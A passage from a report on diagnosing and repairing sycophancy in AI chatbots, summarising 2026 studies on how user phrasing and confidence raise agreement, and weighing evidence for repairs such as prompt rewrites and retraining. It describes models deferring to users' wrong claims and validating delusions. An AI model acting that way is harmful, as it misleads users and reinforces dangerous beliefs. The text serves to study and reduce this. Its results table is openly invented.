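Redesign can also begin without internal evidence. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute reduced sycophancy by studying how users phrase their messages. They compared questions with statements that expressed the same content, and varied how certain the statements sounded, whether they were in the first person, and whether they affirmed or denied something.

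Models were substantially more sycophantic when they replied to statements than when they replied to questions. Sycophancy rose steadily with the user's certainty and was higher for first-person statements. The researchers had models turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. If the man wrote "I'm sure the headlines contain instructions for me", the model would first rewrite it as "Do the headlines contain instructions for me?" This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

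A developer can add this step to a product without touching the model's weights, and an outsider can test it on a closed chatbot. Its main weakness is that the rewritten question leaves out how certain the man is, and his certainty is a warning sign. A careful developer would have the chatbot use the rewritten question to work out what is true and the original message to work out how to talk to him. The experiments measured replies, so a trial would be needed to find out whether users end up better off.

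Rephrasing may also need to go further than adding a question mark. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026), every message that contained a user's opinion also asked the model for the answer, yet all 14 open models followed the opinions to some extent. The tests used about 42,000 factual questions and 21 ways of presenting an opinion. Opinions expressed with doubt had the least influence, as Dubois and colleagues also found. Claims of expertise and social pressure made little difference, with accuracy varying by at most two percentage points between versions.

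The most damaging version presented a wrong answer as shared, using the wording "we think the answer is X" and then "what do we think the answer is?" Accuracy fell from about 57% to 28%. Some of this drop may not be sycophancy, because a model that repeats X has answered the literal question correctly. A developer could still have the product remove both the "we" and the claim, then test whether that helps.

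### The least evidence for five repairs

The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on the repair. This table gives the minimum for five common cases.

| Problem | Repair | Least evidence needed | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguard | Add the crisis message, age check or session limit | A test account that shows it is missing, then a test that it works | Unnecessary |
| Harmful persona prompt | Rewrite or remove the prompt | The same chats with and without the prompt, using the same model | Unnecessary |
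| Training reward | Change the reward and retrain | Training records, plus an audit of versions trained with and without the reward | Useful for screening training data |
| Unknown trigger | Find the trigger, then retrain or add a check | New chats that reproduce the failure and isolate its cause | Most useful here, for deciding which chats to try |
| Repair with side effects | Adjust the repair or choose another | Tests of the harmful behaviour and of the good behaviour it might damage | Necessary only if the repair changes the activations |

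Adding a missing safeguard requires only modest evidence because it costs little and is easy to reverse. If an app has no helpline message, for example, the company should add one without waiting for a trial. It needs stronger evidence before adopting a measure that could drive users away from help, such as ending every conversation that mentions suicide.

A harmful persona prompt is nearly as simple to diagnose. When Buchan replaced the casual-friend prompt with one that described an expert giving an honest assessment, the model's agreement on the sycophantic topics fell to 2%. This comparison showed that the prompt was responsible, without anyone having to find a direction for friendliness inside the model. The developer would still have to repeat the comparison in the finished product, where memory and other instructions might change the result.

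When a training reward is the suspected cause, outsiders can establish that a new version is more sycophantic, but they usually need the company's records to tell which change in training made it so. The company can train two small versions that differ only in that reward and audit both. Persona vectors might flag the worst training data sooner, but the evidence that justifies changing the reward comes from comparing the two versions.

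Looking inside a model is most useful when nobody knows what triggers a failure. Suppose a chatbot validates delusions in 1% of conversations and the auditors can't find what those conversations have in common. A latent that is active in most of them might suggest a cause, such as a long run of short, urgent messages. The auditors would then write new chats with and without that pattern. If the failures follow the pattern, the developer has enough to begin a repair, whether or not the latent was part of the mechanism. If they don't, the latent suggested the wrong cause, and the developer has wasted only the test chats.

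Repairs with side effects need at least two measurements. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) identifies one side effect in its title, and its subtitle adds that a repair should preserve the model's ability to update. Seo and colleagues provide a way to measure both sycophancy and updating. Their sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that a model abandons when the user suggests a wrong one. Their correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it fixes when the user suggests the right one. The results below are invented and compare two repairs.

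| | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 40% | 60% |
| Repair A | 10% | 55% |
| Repair B | 10% | 15% |

A company that measured only sycophancy would think the repairs were equally good, even though Repair B mostly made the chatbot ignore what users tell it. The larger models that Seo and colleagues tested were better at resisting wrong suggestions but no better at recovering from their own errors, so improvement on one measure does not guarantee improvement on the other.

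If the repair uses steering or capping, the developer also needs to compare it with random changes of the same size and with a plain instruction. For any of the five repairs, an audit is enough to show that the chatbot now agrees less, but showing that users are safer takes an outcome study.
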